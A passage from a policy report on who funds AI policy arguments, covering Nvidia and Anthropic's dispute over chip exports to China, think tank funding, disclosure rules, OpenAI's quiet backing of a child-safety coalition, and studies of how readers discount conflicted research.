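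A company can consistently want limits that it designs with its rivals and object to limits that a legislature designs, perhaps because it thinks officials would write them badly. Joint limits could also protect the leading companies from competitors. But if Chinese developers used every day of a six-week delay to catch up, they would close nearly half of a three-month lead. Executives who accept that delay voluntarily will find it harder to argue that a month of compulsory safety testing would let China win.

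## Nvidia, Anthropic and expert opinion on chip exports to China

Amodei's call to slow AI development is also an argument for export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) argues that if AI systems that build their own successors are dangerous enough to require slower development, the United States can accept that slowdown only while controls hold back Chinese developers. Anthropic therefore wants tight restrictions on selling AI chips to China, while Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, wants to sell them there.

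Nvidia and Anthropic both say their preferred chip export policy is the way to beat China, but they would profit from opposite policies. Since they share the race framing, it cannot explain why they disagree, but their business interests can. It is harder to say whether the outside experts on each side also agree with whoever pays them.

### The controls and their reversals

In August 2022 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its two flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100. Public rules followed on 7 October, covering powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Under these rules, officials would normally refuse a licence. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the rules drew on ideas from CSET and from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress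 had set up.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits. It sold China the A800 and H800 until the Commerce Department banned them in October 2023, and then the H20, which Lawfare describes as a degraded version of Nvidia's best products.

The second Trump administration has changed its policy on chip exports to China several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on its inventory, according to Fortune (2025). It let sales resume in July, and Trump then said the government would take 15% of the proceeds. In December it allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an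 estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

Nvidia welcomed the deal, but the Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H200 in January 2026. Soon afterwards, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* reported that the government had let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 of the chips.

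Policy tightened again in November 2026. News outlets reported that American intelligence agencies suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Singaporean buyer of Nvidia hardware, of working for Chinese intelligence and cultivating a relationship with Huang. China denies the espionage, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe company secrets had leaked. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned later that month.

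On 19 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres. It also required licences for exports to five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where buyers were likely to pass chips on to China. Four days later, the department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The H200 licences remained in place, and Rhodium Group treats cancelling them as a further step Washington might take.

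### The case for selling

In May 2025 Huang told investors that American policy was based on the false assumption that China could not make its own AI chips. If he is right, a ban only changes who supplies chips to Chinese developers. Huawei would earn the money that Nvidia would have earned and spend it on better chips. Chinese programmers would write their software for Huawei's hardware, which would make it hard to switch back to Nvidia's.

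Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, extends the argument to other countries in *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*. He argues that controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to build their own chips, and that countries that buy Chinese technology would then be locked into those chips as well. On this view, if Nvidia sells freely, Chinese developers stay on American technology, Huawei has fewer customers, and Washington keeps a supply that it could cut off in a crisis.

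That last benefit is awkward for Nvidia, because China's dependence on American chips gives the US leverage only if the US is willing to stop sales, which Nvidia opposes.

The argument also assumes that the Chinese government would let its companies become dependent. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, reports that in November 2025, a month before Trump allowed H200 exports, Chinese authorities told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. Castro writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes sweeping chip restrictions. Castro sees a split between a government that wants self-reliance and companies that want the best hardware. Sales would therefore create some dependence, but the government could limit it.

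Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* (2026) points to a tension between Huang's claims to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they are better and that China already has abundant computing power. If Chinese chips are nearly as good, Nvidia is missing out on little, but if Nvidia's are much better, selling them speeds up Chinese AI. Huang could reply that Chinese chips are adequate but worse, so companies would prefer Nvidia's without needing them, though each chip sold would still add to China's total computing power.

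### The case for withholding

Supporters of controls argue that a developer with more chips can train a better AI model and run it for more users. They also argue that China cannot make enough chips by itself, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* (2025) notes that Huawei promised a single cluster containing more than 520,000 of its new chips in 2026, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker to produce enough memory that year for at most 300,000 chips of an older model.

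Transformer estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, and that this gives it a lead of about seven months in AI models. If both estimates are right, imported chips would add a great deal to China's total, and withholding them would preserve the American lead. Transformer argues that even a few months would give the government time to fix weaknesses in important computer systems before Chinese developers release models that can exploit them. Transformer is funded by Coefficient Giving and is not a neutral judge. But Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made a similar point in 2024, when he said that bans on advanced chips were a problem for his company and money was not.

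Export controls preserve a lead only if they work, and a good deal of restricted hardware still reaches China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It says the true volume is almost certainly larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

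Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records the country where a product was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. Some of these are ordinary servers that need no licence, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. SemiAnalysis, which published the estimate, sells data on the chip industry and does not disclose all its sources.

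Nvidia long disputed such findings, and Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News. Smuggling on this scale weakens the claim that the controls have worked so far, but it does not show that selling openly would be better, because enforcement could improve.

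Rhodium Group estimated how each policy would affect the American lead. It measured the lead by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent computing from American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
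| Enforce controls strictly and cancel H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give the larger lead in every column, but Huang argues that the policy determines how quickly Chinese production grows. If he is entirely right, and controls make China's chip industry succeed while access to American computing makes it fail, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would still give it the larger lead in 2027. On these figures, the case for selling has to rest on what happens after 2030, on the money American companies would earn, or on the value of keeping Chinese programmers on American software, which the measure leaves out. The figures are one firm's projections, and the range from 3 to 17 shows how much they depend on Chinese factories.

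Anthropic and Huang also disagree about how much the next few years matter, which figures on computing power cannot settle. Anthropic thinks AI that improves itself could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, so a temporary lead is worth a lot. Huang regards self-improvement as another step in normal progress, which makes the lead worth less and the lost sales harder to justify.

### What the companies stand to gain

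China supplied 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022 and 13% in 2024, although its sales there nearly tripled in dollars.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and also buys a great deal of computing. In September 2025 Amodei backed the GAIN AI Act, a Republican proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The proposal would help American buyers if chips were scarce, but the benefit may be small because CSIS's *Export Controls* points out that Nvidia makes the H200 and its newest chips through separate supply chains, so selling one to China does not reduce the supply of the other. Nvidia lobbied hard against the proposal and blamed it on "doomers", meaning people who think AI could destroy humanity.

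The companies have each questioned the other's honesty. In spring 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these claims as "tall tales", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning ‘Tall Tales’ About Chip Restrictions*. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic told Fortune that national security mattered more than any one company's interest. The complaint about motives applies equally to Nvidia, and neither company's motive shows whether chips were being smuggled.

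The interests of Nvidia and Anthropic partly overlap. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it now gains when Anthropic does well. Anthropic has continued to argue for export controls since then.

### Who pays the experts

Several think tanks have published arguments for controls. Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, said in January 2025 that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*). Her colleagues Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul made a similar case in The Hill (summarised in CSET, 2025, *Trump gives Nvidia green light to sell advanced AI chips to China*). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits.

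Lennart Heim, RAND's best-known expert on chip exports to China, calculated that even a half-strength version of Nvidia's next chip would outperform the H100 and far exceed the limits set in 2023. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, he discussed the strongest arguments for and against selling to China.

| Organisation | Position on chips for China | Funding on record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
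| CSET | For controls, though two authors warned against overreaction in 2026 | Open Philanthropy, for almost all its income | Whether dependence on one donor has led analysts to hold back |
| RAND | Heim's analysis supports strict limits | US government work; $32 million from Open Philanthropy for technology | Which studies the gifts paid for |
| AEI | For tighter controls | None disclosed, according to the Quincy Institute | The donors' names |
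| Brookings | Kyle Chan recommended controls to Congress | Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, among others | Whether their money supports work on chips |
| ITIF | For targeted enforcement, against sweeping new limits | Not stated in Castro's article | Whether chipmakers are among the donors |
| R Street | For looser controls | Not stated alongside Dalton's comments | Whether chipmakers are among the donors |

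Funding appears to predict positions best at CSET and RAND. Both took large sums from Open Philanthropy, which has ties to Anthropic, and both have produced arguments for the chip export policy Anthropic wants. But Matheny, who led both, held his views on AI before the grants, which suggests that Open Philanthropy mostly chose grantees who already agreed with it rather than changing their views.

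Some organisations reached the same conclusion without money from this source. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress funded, recommended export controls in 2021. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had AI investments that gave the commission a conflict of interest of its own. On the right, the Hudson Institute published David Feith's criticism of the H20 and H200 decisions. Trump had dismissed Feith from the National Security Council in April 2025. Gregory Allen (2025) of CSIS defended the Biden controls before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Suspicion of China is common among these experts and predicts their position at least as well as their funding does.

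The interests of Brookings's technology donors are less clear. They buy Nvidia's chips and compete with Chinese developers, which gives them a reason to favor controls, but some also rent computing to customers abroad and could lose business under the November rule. No one could have predicted from their donations what Chan would recommend.

The clearest exception on the controls side came from CSET. In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026), William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote that the allegations about Huang did not prove that any technology had leaked or that any particular policy change was justified. They published it on 11 November, when the scandal was helping supporters of tighter rules. The exception is small, because Hannas and Chang did not argue for more chip sales. But an organisation that simply served its donor's interest would have had little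 reason to publish the paper.

ITIF's position is milder than Nvidia's. Castro accepts that the United States has a legitimate interest in keeping advanced chips from China's military, but he objects to three bills before Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would extend controls to cloud computing, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual sales, and the Chip Security Act would require security features in chips. He argues that the bills could raise costs for American companies or make even sales that comply with existing rules uncertain. These objections would be reasonable from an analyst with no industry money, but without the donors' names, nobody can test whether money helps to explain them.

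Nvidia also promotes outside arguments that suit it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress* reports that the company openly shared on X an opinion piece by Aaron Ginn, the co-founder of an AI company, and added that the H20 controls "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership". Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026), a blog post, quotes the Midas Project on a more suspicious episode, in which about a dozen right-wing influencers attacked an export bill within 27 hours in nearly identical words, two of them with the same typing error. The blog guessed that Nvidia had paid for the posts. The shared wording is good evidence of coordination, but it does not show who organised the posts.

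Nvidia won its largest concessions while many of the best-known think tank experts were arguing against them, so expert opinion may have mattered less than access to the administration. Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* describes a sharp rise in Nvidia's lobbying spending but presents Huang's personal relationship with the president as more important. When Trump defended the H20 deal in August 2025, he called the chip "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this echoed what Nvidia was saying in private. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's export control bureau had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on control policy and licences.

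### Fear of retaliation

A company's money can also discourage research that the company does not fund. In autumn 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, published an account of "widespread fear" among think tank researchers and policy experts whose work went against Nvidia's interests. He had spoken to a wide range of people and collected rumours that Nvidia had tried to get critics fired or to place hostile stories about them in the press. He found no proof of wrongdoing, but he thought the fear was distorting the debate whether or not it was justified. The blog Astral Codex Ten was citing Adler's account by that October, according to *Steven Adler*, a page in an index to the blog.

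Five people told The Wire China that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives had dismissed supporters of export controls as dumb or uninformed. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025 that criticised Nvidia. He said the company asked within an hour to meet him, and told him there was no evidence of smuggling. A company is entitled to argue with its critics, and a prompt request for a meeting is not retaliation, though a junior analyst might find the same request from one of the world's most valuable companies more worrying than Hammond did.

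In statements to The Wire China, Nvidia defended its policy but did not address how it treats critics. A spokesperson said that commercial chip sales were no more a threat to national security than sales of airliners or pickup trucks, which need no such controls. The company said Biden's rules had cost the public billions of dollars in tax revenue and enriched Huawei without any benefit.

Adler's account has the same limits as Egeland and Pelopidas's interviews with nuclear analysts, and some of its own. The nuclear analysts described their own self-censorship, but much of what Adler reports is rumour about what Nvidia might do, and people who favour controls have a reason to describe Nvidia as a bully. Still, if fear has led researchers to leave out findings, the published record understates support for controls. It could also understate support for chip sales among researchers who depend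 on Open Philanthropy. Only confidential interviews on both sides could show how large either effect is.

Adler also heard that major AI companies disagreed with Nvidia in private but kept quiet because they needed its chips. Anthropic is an obvious exception, though it probably had less to fear than a developer that relied on Nvidia alone, because it also trains its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

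### The Searchlight Institute's board

The Searchlight Institute, a new think tank in Washington, tries to move Democrats towards the centre. It has defended the construction of data centres and argued for lighter regulation of AI. *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules*, an investigation by The Lever published in Jacobin, reports that the institute's board includes Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor. Most of her family's multibillion-dollar fortune comes from her husband's investments in Nvidia. The institute had not disclosed its connection with either of them, but The Lever found her name in its incorporation documents.

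Coxe has a clear conflict of interest. Data centres use many Nvidia chips, so a policy that makes them easier to build could raise the value of her family's holdings. But her board seat does not show that she influenced the institute's views. A centrist think tank might support data centres because it wants economic growth, and its founders may have invited her because she already agreed with them. We also cannot infer Searchlight's position on selling chips to China from its support for data centres.

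The Lever and Jacobin are on the left and oppose Searchlight's attempt to move the Democratic Party to the centre, so they have a reason to look for this kind of connection. The incorporation documents are still better evidence than the rumours about Nvidia, because anyone can check who is listed as a director. A Democratic legislator reading one of the institute's papers on data centres would have had little reason to check those documents.

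## Disclosure rules and what happens when funding is revealed

Disclosure means telling readers or officials who paid for a piece of work, how much they paid, and what rights they have over it. US law requires some groups to disclose some of this, and the rules depend more on a group's legal form than on what it is trying to influence. The Searchlight Institute, for example, has to name its directors in its annual tax return, but no US law requires it to mention Coxe, or any donor, in a paper about data centres.

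### What US law requires

Most think tanks are charities, which must file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. The public version shows broad sources of revenue, such as contributions or investments, but not who gave the money. Charities report the names of large donors only to the IRS. Advocacy groups are often social welfare organisations, known as 501(c)(4)s after a section of the tax code. Since 2020 these organisations have not had to give their donors' names even to the IRS.

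| Who | What they must make public | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Revenue by type, directors, top salaries | Every donor |
| Advocacy nonprofit (501(c)(4)) | The same, plus donors who gave specifically to influence an election | Donors who gave for general purposes |
| Super PAC | Anyone who gives more than $200 a year | Who funds a donor that is itself a nonprofit |
| Nongovernmental witness at a House hearing | Related money from the US government or foreign governments | Grants from companies, foundations and individuals |
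| Influencer paid to praise a product | The tie to the seller | Little, if the influencer complies |
| Influencer paid to promote a political view | Usually nothing | The sponsor |

Private foundations must list their grants, even when the recipient may keep its donors private, but companies need not list what they give directly to think tanks. Open Philanthropy also published its grants voluntarily. This is partly why much more is known about its gifts to RAND and CSET than about chipmakers' gifts to think tanks, and why a comparison based on public records will tend to make foundations look like the bigger influence.

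Witnesses at House hearings fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form. The only funding they must report on it is from governments, so a RAND analyst would list federal contracts but not gifts from Open Philanthropy. They must also say whether they are directors or advisers of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate, where Alstott testified about existential risks, has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees. The Quincy Institute found that many think tank witnesses in the House ignore the form, while others volunteer more than it requires. For example, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, testifying about a Pentagon plan for swarms of drones, disclosed money from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics.

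The Federal Trade Commission requires anyone paid to endorse a product, including influencers, to say so. These rules cover things for sale, so they probably don't apply to a video arguing that America must beat China. The Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign money, has declined to make influencers disclose payments from campaigns. The two women who labelled their posts for Build American AI as advertisements therefore probably did more than the law required.

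Congress has not passed the Think Tank Transparency Act, introduced in 2023, which would make think tanks report their foreign funding to the Justice Department. It would have covered the UAE embassy's payment to CNAS, but not funding from Nvidia or Coefficient Giving. Quincy wants a broader law requiring every nonprofit that tries to influence policy to name corporate and government donors who give more than $10,000. Like Quincy's tracker, the proposal leaves out private foundations and individuals.

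A law covering all donors would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their lists of major donors, because the requirement burdened freedom of association. The argument goes back to 1958, when the court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list, which would have exposed members to reprisals. Donors to unpopular causes still have reason to fear harassment. That concern is weaker when the donor is a large company with business before the committee that reads the report. A rule limited to such donors, or to congressional witnesses, might have a better chance in court.

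### Europe's register and journals' rules

Groups that want to meet senior European Commission officials or speak at European Parliament committee hearings generally have to join the EU's Transparency Register, which covers think tanks as well as lobbyists. Under rules adopted in 2021, a nonprofit on the register must name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and supplied more than 10% of its budget.

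This threshold shows when an organisation depends on one funder. CSET would have to name Open Philanthropy, for example. But a think tank with a budget of €100 million could take €9 million from a chipmaker without naming it. The nuclear analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed were careful with minor donors too, so a percentage threshold would miss some of the money that affects what people write.

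The American Economic Association's journals require authors to disclose financial support from interested parties totaling $10,000 or more over three years, and to say whether an interested party supplied the data. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, by Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, reports that about 90% of high-impact medical journals already had a disclosure policy by 2006, the year the first leading economics journal adopted one.

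Journals seldom check what authors tell them. In the 2026 study of social media research, most papers with industry ties disclosed none of them. Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and found that 78% considered their own past disclosures adequate, but only 2% thought economists in general disclose adequately. They suspect that disclosure is inadequate because of a lack of enforcement, since punishments are rare and little publicised. They also cite a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that some authors had deliberately left out conflicts to keep their credibility with policymakers.

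### Rating think tanks on openness

The law doesn't require think tanks to name their donors, so outsiders have graded them on what they choose to reveal. For its 2025 report, the Quincy Institute gave each of 50 leading American think tanks up to five stars. A think tank earned one star for publishing a list of donors, one if the list contained no anonymous gifts of $10,000 or more, and one for updating it every year. It earned two more for giving exact amounts, or one more for grouping donors into at least four ranges by gift size.

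Nine of the 50 think tanks (18%) counted as fully transparent, with four or five stars, including Quincy, which gave itself four. Another 23 were partly transparent, and 18 (36%) revealed no donors. Only four gave exact amounts: the Stimson Center, the Middle East Institute, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Berggruen Institute, which has one donor.

Some well-known institutions fell in the middle. Brookings accepted just under $4 million from nine anonymous sources in 2023. It says it grants anonymity only to some foundations and individuals, never to companies or governments. The top band on the Council on Foreign Relations' list of corporate members starts at $100,000, so a company that gave $10 million would look the same as one that gave $100,000. The American Enterprise Institute disclosed nothing, but the moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop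 Grumman for their "philanthropic support".

Between 2021 and 2024, 34% of the think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee came from institutions that disclose no donors. These institutions make up a similar share of the ranking, so secrecy does not seem to have reduced their invitations to testify.

A high score doesn't mean readers can connect a donor to a particular report. CNAS has four stars, for example, but its donor list would not have revealed that the UAE embassy had paid for a private version of its drone paper. Quincy's test covers who gave and how much, but not what the donor received or whether it saw drafts.

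### OpenAI's child safety coalition

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure to pass such rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. On 9 January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had agreed on a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children and given parents control over their children's use of AI.

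OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public from the start, but its role in the campaign was not. The San Francisco Standard reported in April that three OpenAI lawyers had formed the campaign's committee on 8 January, the day before the announcement, and that OpenAI was its only funder. Mysterium VPN, which summarises the report, sells software that can get around age checks and so has its own interest in the subject. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the act, citing The Wall Street Journal. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $3 million on lobbying in all of 2025, according to Futurism.

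In February the campaign emailed child safety groups to ask for their support, describing the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in a legally required notice in the fine print of an attached flyer. By March the notice was gone, and the campaign, now called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, did not mention OpenAI on its homepage or membership page.

The campaign may have dropped the notice because the law no longer required it. Under California law, ballot measure campaigns must name their largest funders in their advertising, but in February the partners put the measure on hold and decided to negotiate with the legislature. The March emails asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities.

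The coalition launched on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Two resigned after learning of OpenAI's involvement, and another learned of it only when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader told the newspaper that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling" and that the emails were "pretty misleading". The list of priorities was vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that left probably objected more to the funder and the concealment than to the policy.

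Other groups knew about OpenAI's role and opposed the measure on its merits. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined child safety advocates that month in asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely. They argued that it gave children too little protection and limited families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. Gizmodo notes another possible interest: Altman also heads a company that sells age verification. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted rules for children and also wanted rules it could accept. Knowing who paid for the coalition would have let a legislator weigh both possibilities. The membership list alone suggested 14 independent voices, and some members did not know they had joined OpenAI's campaign.

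OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions, and its June statement on political advocacy did not mention the coalition. Its denial of super PAC donations is consistent with funding a state campaign committee, but it also promised to argue its case "directly, transparently, and in our own name". The February and March emails did not meet that standard, though they were sent before the statement, which may reflect a change of practice.

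The company's next large gift in this field was more open. In November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for an international research network that is developing ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for children. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Readers of that research will know who paid and on what terms, but the money may still shape which risks the network chooses to measure.

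### Public First Action

The finances of Public First Action, which favours AI regulation, are also only partly visible. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the group in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It is a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs (Axios, 2026), and it supports safeguards for advanced AI, limits on chip exports and states' right to pass their own AI laws. Anthropic, its best-known donor, has a business interest in the chip limits.

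Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026. By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given nothing further, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had therefore supplied at most a quarter of the total. In July it gave another $20 million, bringing its contribution to $40 million (Anthropic, 2026).

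These appear to be the only large gifts to the nonprofit on the public record. It does not have to name its other donors, and in that respect it is as much a dark money group as Build American AI. Some of the rest of the money may have gone directly to the super PACs, which must identify their donors. Those disclosures revealed that Amodei had given $1 million of his own money, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

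People misunderstood even the announced gift because they didn't know its terms. Observers widely expected the first $20 million to pay for election advertising, but Anthropic later told Transformer that it had barred the use of the money to influence federal elections (Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*).

Even with the restriction, Anthropic's donation can increase what Public First Action spends on elections. Suppose the group had planned to spend $20 million on public education and $20 million on elections, all from other donors. If Anthropic's money pays for the education, the group can move the other donors' $20 million to elections and still meet Anthropic's terms. The restricted money may also increase what the group can legally spend on campaigns. A 501(c)(4) must work mainly for social welfare, which lawyers usually take to mean that elections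 account for less than half of its spending, so each extra dollar of education allows almost another dollar of campaigning. Anthropic may still have meant the restriction sincerely. Axios quotes it as saying that it wanted to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

Anthropic put its own name on its gifts, while the groups that OpenAI's coalition recruited had to find out who was paying. But voters who see an advertisement from either side's network will seldom learn who is behind it. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. The Campaign Legal Center argues that stricter transparency rules would help but would not solve the problem while companies can spend without limit.

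### What readers do with the information

Barrios and colleagues found that a conflict of interest reduces trust by 28%. In autumn 2023, they surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Each participant read short descriptions of nine research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned something about the author, such as a consulting fee or a political donation, and said how this changed their trust. The researchers varied these details at random, so differences in trust between versions show the effect of the details.

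Participants answered in words, which the team converted to percentages by counting "seriously" as a 50% change in trust and "somewhat" as 20%. A different conversion would change the 28% average but would affect comparisons between conflicts less, because the same conversion applies to all of them.

Barrios and colleagues also calculated that a conflicted paper has 39% less value than a similar one without a conflict, where value means how far the paper should move a reader's beliefs. This loss is larger than the fall in trust because readers suspect some papers before learning of a conflict. Suppose a reader would give 100 points of trust to a paper that certainly had no conflict and 61 to one that certainly had. The team found potential conflicts in 39% of the papers the *American Economic Review* published between 2019 and 2023. (The match with the 39% loss of value is a coincidence.)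 A reader who doesn't know whether a paper has a conflict should therefore start at about 85 points, which is 0.61 × 100 + 0.39 × 61. Learning of a conflict lowers their trust from 85 to 61, a fall of 28%, while the loss of value is the full drop from 100 to 61.

If trust falls by a fraction *r* when readers learn of a conflict of interest, and a fraction *λ* of papers have such a conflict, the loss of value is *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)). The more common conflicts are, the more this loss exceeds the fall in trust.

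In the example, poor disclosure also hurts authors who have no conflict of interest. Readers can't tell them apart from authors who do, so both get 85 points. Believable disclosure would shift trust from conflicted papers to the others, giving authors without a conflict 100 points and conflicted authors 61.

One of the nine descriptions tested this directly. It described a study that used a credit card company's data to examine a digital payment system. Participants' trust fell by 52%, the largest drop in the survey, when they learned that the company could review the paper before publication. It rose by 12% when they learned that the company had given up that right. The formula predicts a rise of about 14% if readers assume that a fifth of papers depend on restricted data, roughly the share in the *American Economic Review*. Economists accounted for almost all of the gain. Their trust rose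 by about 20%, while the general public's rose by a statistically insignificant 3%, perhaps because few people outside research know what a right of review is.

The size of a payment mattered much less than its terms. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust in a study of a trading strategy by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. Yet Quincy's ratings give the most credit for disclosing exact dollar amounts, and most rules on nonprofits and elections concern names and amounts. When an AI paper relies on a developer's private data, a reader would learn more from one sentence on whether the company could block publication than from the size of the grant.

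Experts were more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When a study of supermarket mergers came from an author who had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company, specialists in competition economics cut their trust by 23% and financial economists by 39%. When a study of a trading strategy came from an author with a $1 million consulting fee, financial economists cut their trust by only 15% and competition specialists by 36%. Greater knowledge cannot explain both results. The forensic psychologists who thought that allegiance affected other people in their profession may have had the same blind spot. This leniency is a particular problem for peer review, because editors usually ask specialists in the author's field to judge the paper.

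Doctors respond to funding in a similar way. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of imaginary drug trials to about 500 American specialists in internal medicine, randomly varying the quality of the trial and who had paid for it. The 269 who replied were about half as willing to prescribe a drug tested with industry money as one tested with a grant from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Industry funding made them less willing to prescribe whether the trial was careful or weak.

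Whether that is an overreaction depends on what readers can see. Lundh and colleagues' comparison suggests that a rigorous design does not remove the doubt by itself. But a rule of thumb for all sponsored trials also discounts those that compared a drug with its strongest rival and published the result whatever it was. A company has less reason to run the better trial if it knows doctors will halve their trust however it runs the trial. The credit card result suggests a remedy, because disclosing good terms raised trust where disclosing only the sponsor's involvement would have lowered it.

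Barrios and colleagues used research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy, to check whether readers discount papers with conflicts of interest by the right amount. Every paper with a central bank author found a significant effect on output, but only half of the others did. If bias explains the whole difference, a reader who follows Bayes's rule should cut their trust by 16% on learning that the author works for a central bank. In the closest case in the survey, an author who had testified for the US Justice Department, readers cut their trust by 14.5%. The match is encouraging, but it rests on a single topic, and central banks may employ economists who already expected the policy to work.

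People may react less to a conflict of interest in practice than in a survey that draws their attention to it. In the two economics journals that Barrios and colleagues examined, other researchers cited conflicted papers about as often as the rest. In a study of a University of Chicago programme that recommends new research to family doctors, medical articles that disclosed industry ties were 7% to 16.5% less likely to be recommended than similar ones. That effect is much smaller than the survey would suggest. Barrios and colleagues think evaluators may hold back because they fear offending influential authors. A simpler explanation is that busy readers often skip the disclosure statement. A legislative aide reading a think tank report is probably more like these readers than like the survey participants.

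### What disclosure does to the people who give advice

Disclosure could also change what authors write. If it made them more careful, even readers who skipped the notice would benefit. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, an estimator saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. An adviser could examine the jar closely and send the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the advisers who gained from high guesses knew that the estimator would be told about the incentive.

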